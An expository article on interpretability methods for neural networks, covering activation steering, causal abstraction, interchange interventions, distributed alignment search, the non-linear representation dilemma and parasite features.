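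Along the curve, the model's answer shifted from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer from the task.

To measure this, they also fitted a curve through the model's normal output probabilities and calculated how far each path strayed from it. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 on curved paths and 0.93 on straight ones. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and on average the curved paths were 2.8 times closer to normal behaviour. The researchers then searched for internal states that would produce a normal sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the states they found matched the curved path with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight path. The match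 was poorer for ages (0.47 against 0.24).

These results are good evidence that the model uses a state's position along the curve. If its later layers treated each day as a separate direction, we would not expect a path from Monday to Thursday to pass through Tuesday. But the states came from layer 28 of 32, and with so little processing left, we would expect them to resemble the output to some degree.

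The same caution applies to a second experiment, on a small model that predicts video of a car in a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the model's internal states, so the agreement between the two is partly built in. The predicted images are more convincing evidence. Curved steering moved the car smoothly up the hill, while straight steering blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination.

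The curved method requires much more prior knowledge than adding a vector. Someone has to know which concept to look for and have examples of each of its values, which is easy for weekdays and hard for something like dishonesty. A failed attempt at straight-line steering is weak evidence about whether the model uses a concept, because the push may have been in the right general direction but still moved the activations out of the region where the model works normally.

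### Causal relevance and causal role

Changing behaviour by intervening on a component establishes the component's *causal relevance*, meaning the behaviour depends on it in some way. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from the component's *causal role*, which is the operation it performs. For example, removing the synergistic heads of a language model damaged its answers but did not reveal what those heads compute.

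The size of the damage is a poor guide even to relevance. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, which found that after researchers switch off attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by amounts that vary with the input. A useful head can therefore look unimportant. Silencing a part can also make it look more important than it is. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary silencing had disturbed other circuits, so its immediate effect overstated how much the song depends on that region.

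When components can stand in for each other, researchers have to disable them together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Each half could evidently hold the plan and restore it in the other. Neither recordings nor silencing one half could have established this. Testing the use of grammatical number in BERT's layer 8 similarly requires removing it at several words at once.

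To identify a component's role, researchers have to say what they think it does and work out what else would follow. The BERT study partly does this. If the early and middle layers pass the noun's number on to the blank, then removing the number information at the noun should hurt performance only before the transfer, and removing it at the blank should hurt only afterwards. Both predictions held, with the change at about layer 8, and a general disturbance of the model would not produce that pattern.

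Removing a state can test only whether it matters, because removal does not substitute a different value. If a unit is thought to hold the sum of two numbers, wiping it should spoil the answer, but so would wiping a unit that held only one of the numbers. A sharper test is to replace the unit's state with its state from another input and predict exactly which wrong answer the network will give.

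## Testing use by matching a network to an algorithm

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first adds x and y and then adds z to the result. As an algorithm, this proposal has one intermediate variable, S:

S = x + y

output = S + z.

To test it, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a *base* (1, 2, 3) and a *source* (4, 6, 9), and picks out the part of the internal state that supposedly holds S, which should be 3 in the base run and 10 in the source run. The researcher then repeats the base run but overwrites that part with its state from the source run. Since z is still 3, the network should output 10 + 3 = 13 if it follows the algorithm. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching.

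The answer 13 is wrong for both inputs, whose correct sums are 6 and 19, so the network is unlikely to give it by accident. The answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the copied state held only x, 10 if it held only y, and 16 if it held y + z. The test can't distinguish a state that stores x + y from one that stores x and y separately and leaves the addition to later layers, since both would produce 13.

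The theory behind such tests is *causal abstraction*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. The system's states must be translatable into values of the algorithm's variables, so that an intervention on the system has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. In the paper's example, two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) from two bits. Both units are 0 if the bits are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. The translation is "equal" when the two units match and "different" when they don't, so it ignores which bit was larger.

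*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network stores each variable. Researchers therefore usually use *constructive* abstraction, a stricter version that gives each variable its own block of the network's state.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of tested interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If 930 of 1,000 interventions produce the predicted answer, the accuracy is 93%. Guessing would score about 50% on a task with two possible answers.

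### Learning the map

Often no single unit holds the variable. Suppose a layer with two units stores S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and z along (−0.8, 0.6), and the output layer computes −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + z. The base state is then (−0.6, 4.2) and the source state is (−1.2, 13.4). Copying the first unit from the source into the base gives an answer of 6.12, and copying the second gives 18.88. Copying only the component along (0.6, 0.8) gives the state (3.6, 9.8) and the predicted answer, 13.

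*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such directions. It multiplies the state h by a rotation matrix Q, which describes the same state in new coordinates, and reserves some of these coordinates for the variable. It then replaces them with their values from the source run and rotates the result back:

h′ = Q⁻¹((1 − D)Qh_base + DQh_source),

where D selects the reserved coordinates. The network continues from h′ and gives an answer. Gradient descent adjusts Q, but not the network's weights, until the answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researcher measures the final accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

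DAS is a form of symbolic decoding, because the learned alignment map translates part of an internal state into a named value such as "S = 10". Unlike a probe, it must also pass a causal test, in which writing that 10 into another run has to change the answer as a sum of 10 would.

### Number variables in trained networks

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used DAS on small networks that had learned to match a quantity. Each network received between 1 and 20 items followed by a trigger, then had to produce the same number of responses and stop. The data contained no explicit labels for numbers, and training excluded the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17.

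Grant and colleagues compared two programs. The first keeps a single count, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and stops when the count reaches zero. A second variable, the phase, records whether the trigger has appeared. The other program counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. The one-count program better fitted recurrent networks trained with three kinds of item. They conclude that these networks had developed variables for the count and the phase without being given number symbols.

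These variables differed somewhat from those of a computer program, which would copy 19 as reliably as 2. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or when the old and new counts were far apart. People show similar effects in many number tasks. Grant and colleagues note that the networks get more practice with small numbers during training, which may explain part of the pattern. The count also was not confined to particular units. In one 20-unit network, two units visibly followed the count, but copying both produced the predicted behaviour only 40% of the time.

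Small changes to the task or the network altered the result. When the items and the responses were the same token, rotations fitted poorly. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, which can also stretch the space and use directions that are not at right angles. Accuracy rose above 95% for one type of recurrent network, but for both programs. The single count is the number of items minus the number of responses, so a linear map can convert one program's variables into the other's. The researchers therefore did not conclude that these networks had a distinct count and phase.

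Two-layer transformers solved the task without keeping a running count. When the researchers replaced the latest state after the first layer with one from another sequence, the transformers behaved as before in 96% of cases, apparently because they recomputed the quantity from the earlier tokens at every step.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible map is allowed. They proved that a suitable map then exists between any network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

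1. Someone could in principle list all the possible inputs one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that clearly produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
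5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. The second is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers, and Sutter and colleagues proved a version of it for transformers with random starting weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all their tokens.

The addition example shows how the proof works. Each internal state identifies its input, so a map can give the state new coordinates that each identify the whole input. After an interchange intervention, the coordinate reserved for S identifies the source, (4, 6, 9), and the other coordinates identify the base, (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any internal state it has not already used. In the proof, the map translates it into a state from which the network outputs 13. The third assumption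 guarantees that such a state exists.

The map has therefore done the addition, and the network only has to be able to output 13. If the proposed algorithm added y and z first, another map could translate the mixture into a state that produces 16. The same network would then pass the test for both algorithms, regardless of how it actually computes its answer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that maps like this can be learned. In one experiment they trained networks to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two inputs are equal. The training forced the second layer to store the values of "a and b" and "b and c". An equivalent algorithm, "b and (a or c)", uses different intermediate variables. With linear maps, accuracy in that layer was near-perfect for the algorithm the network had been trained to use and about 75% for the other. With non-linear maps, the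 difference almost disappeared.

Sutter and colleagues dropped the theorem's fifth assumption in their experiment with language models. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one yes/no variable, which records whether the giver is the first person named. The experiment used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task during training. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size before any training, when their weights were still random.

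The score counts only answers given after an intervention, so a model can score 100% on a task it cannot do. A random network's states still encode the sentence, and for each name, some states make the network output it. The map can learn to decode the sentence, compute the answer and supply a state that produces it.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, passing the test is almost no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

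### Restricting the map

The case for linear maps assumes that networks store the variables they use in linear form, and that a linear map is too simple to carry out the algorithm itself. The Pythia results give this case some support. On the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while the most complex map was near perfect throughout. But the first assumption is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, which has known counterexamples. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map's low score does not show that the variable is missing.

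*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) challenges the second premise. It describes a hypothetical language model with an extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can define a coordinate halfway between the gender direction and the verb direction. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man also pushes the state along the verb direction, which can change "is" to "are". Gender then seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender unit.

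Ordinary sentences would expose this particular mistake, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" too. Other cases are harder to detect. Suppose that in the addition network one unit holds the total, t, which determines the output, and another holds an unused copy of x + y, called c. The linear map

(c, t) → (c, t − c)

is invertible. It turns the base state (3, 6) into (3, 3) and the source state (10, 19) into (10, 9). Copying the first coordinate gives (10, 3), which translates back into c = 10 and t = 13. The network answers 13, as the algorithm predicts, and the same thing happens for every pair of inputs. The accuracy is 100%, but c affects nothing. Overwriting c alone would reveal this, since the answer would stay at 6, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which direction is the unused copy.

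Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such parasite features in models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In a 2024 reply to an earlier criticism, Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention is not inherently wrong because it uses directions the network normally ignores. That is reasonable if the goal is to control the network, but not if it is to find out which information the network uses.

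Another option is to allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity, on the premise that a variable the network uses should be easier to extract than one the map has to construct. Training the largest Pythia model did reduce the complexity required. An eight-layer map worked even on random weights, while one- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only later in training. But a network could use a variable that it stores in a complicated way, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the limit. Researchers who use probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

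The most promising reply is to require that the map work on new inputs, since a map that has only memorised what to do with its training examples should fail on others. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the 410-million-parameter model by training the maps on one set of names and testing them on another. When the model's weights were random, even complex maps now failed. When the model was trained, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear ones were reasonably accurate.

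However, the result depends on what counts as new. The random models passed when the sentences were new but the names were familiar. In the "and/or" experiment, the maps for the wrong algorithm also worked on newly drawn inputs. A test with new names is informative only if the network stores the order of the names separately from the names, which is again an assumption about its code. Generalisation also does not rule out parasite features, since the map that uses c works for any numbers.

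Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. According to Geiger and colleagues, early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped onto the program's states in the right order. A series of "triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues think generalisation and prediction are the best context for examining which maps to accept.

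All three restrictions involve a judgement about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues account for this by defining a match between an algorithm and a network relative to a class V of permitted maps, much as V-information is defined relative to a class of readers. An accuracy of 95% with rotations is therefore a different finding from 95% with an eight-layer map, and researchers should report the class along with the score.

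### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims about networks fail to generalise because they go beyond the evidence for them. They sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates observing a system, intervening on it, and asking what would have happened in a particular case if conditions had been different. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless a user finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the refusal.

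| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | A reader can decode refusal from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| For one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

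Interchange interventions belong in the second row. High accuracy supports the claim that, for the tested inputs and the chosen class of maps, certain swaps change the network's answers as the algorithm predicts. It does not show that the network uses this algorithm and no other.

Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Grant and colleagues' two counting programs are an example, because linear maps fitted both programs when items and responses were the same token. In the networks trained with several kinds of item, rotations fitted one program better. But a rotation keeps the variables at right angles, so this result is good evidence about the algorithm only if the network keeps them at right angles too.
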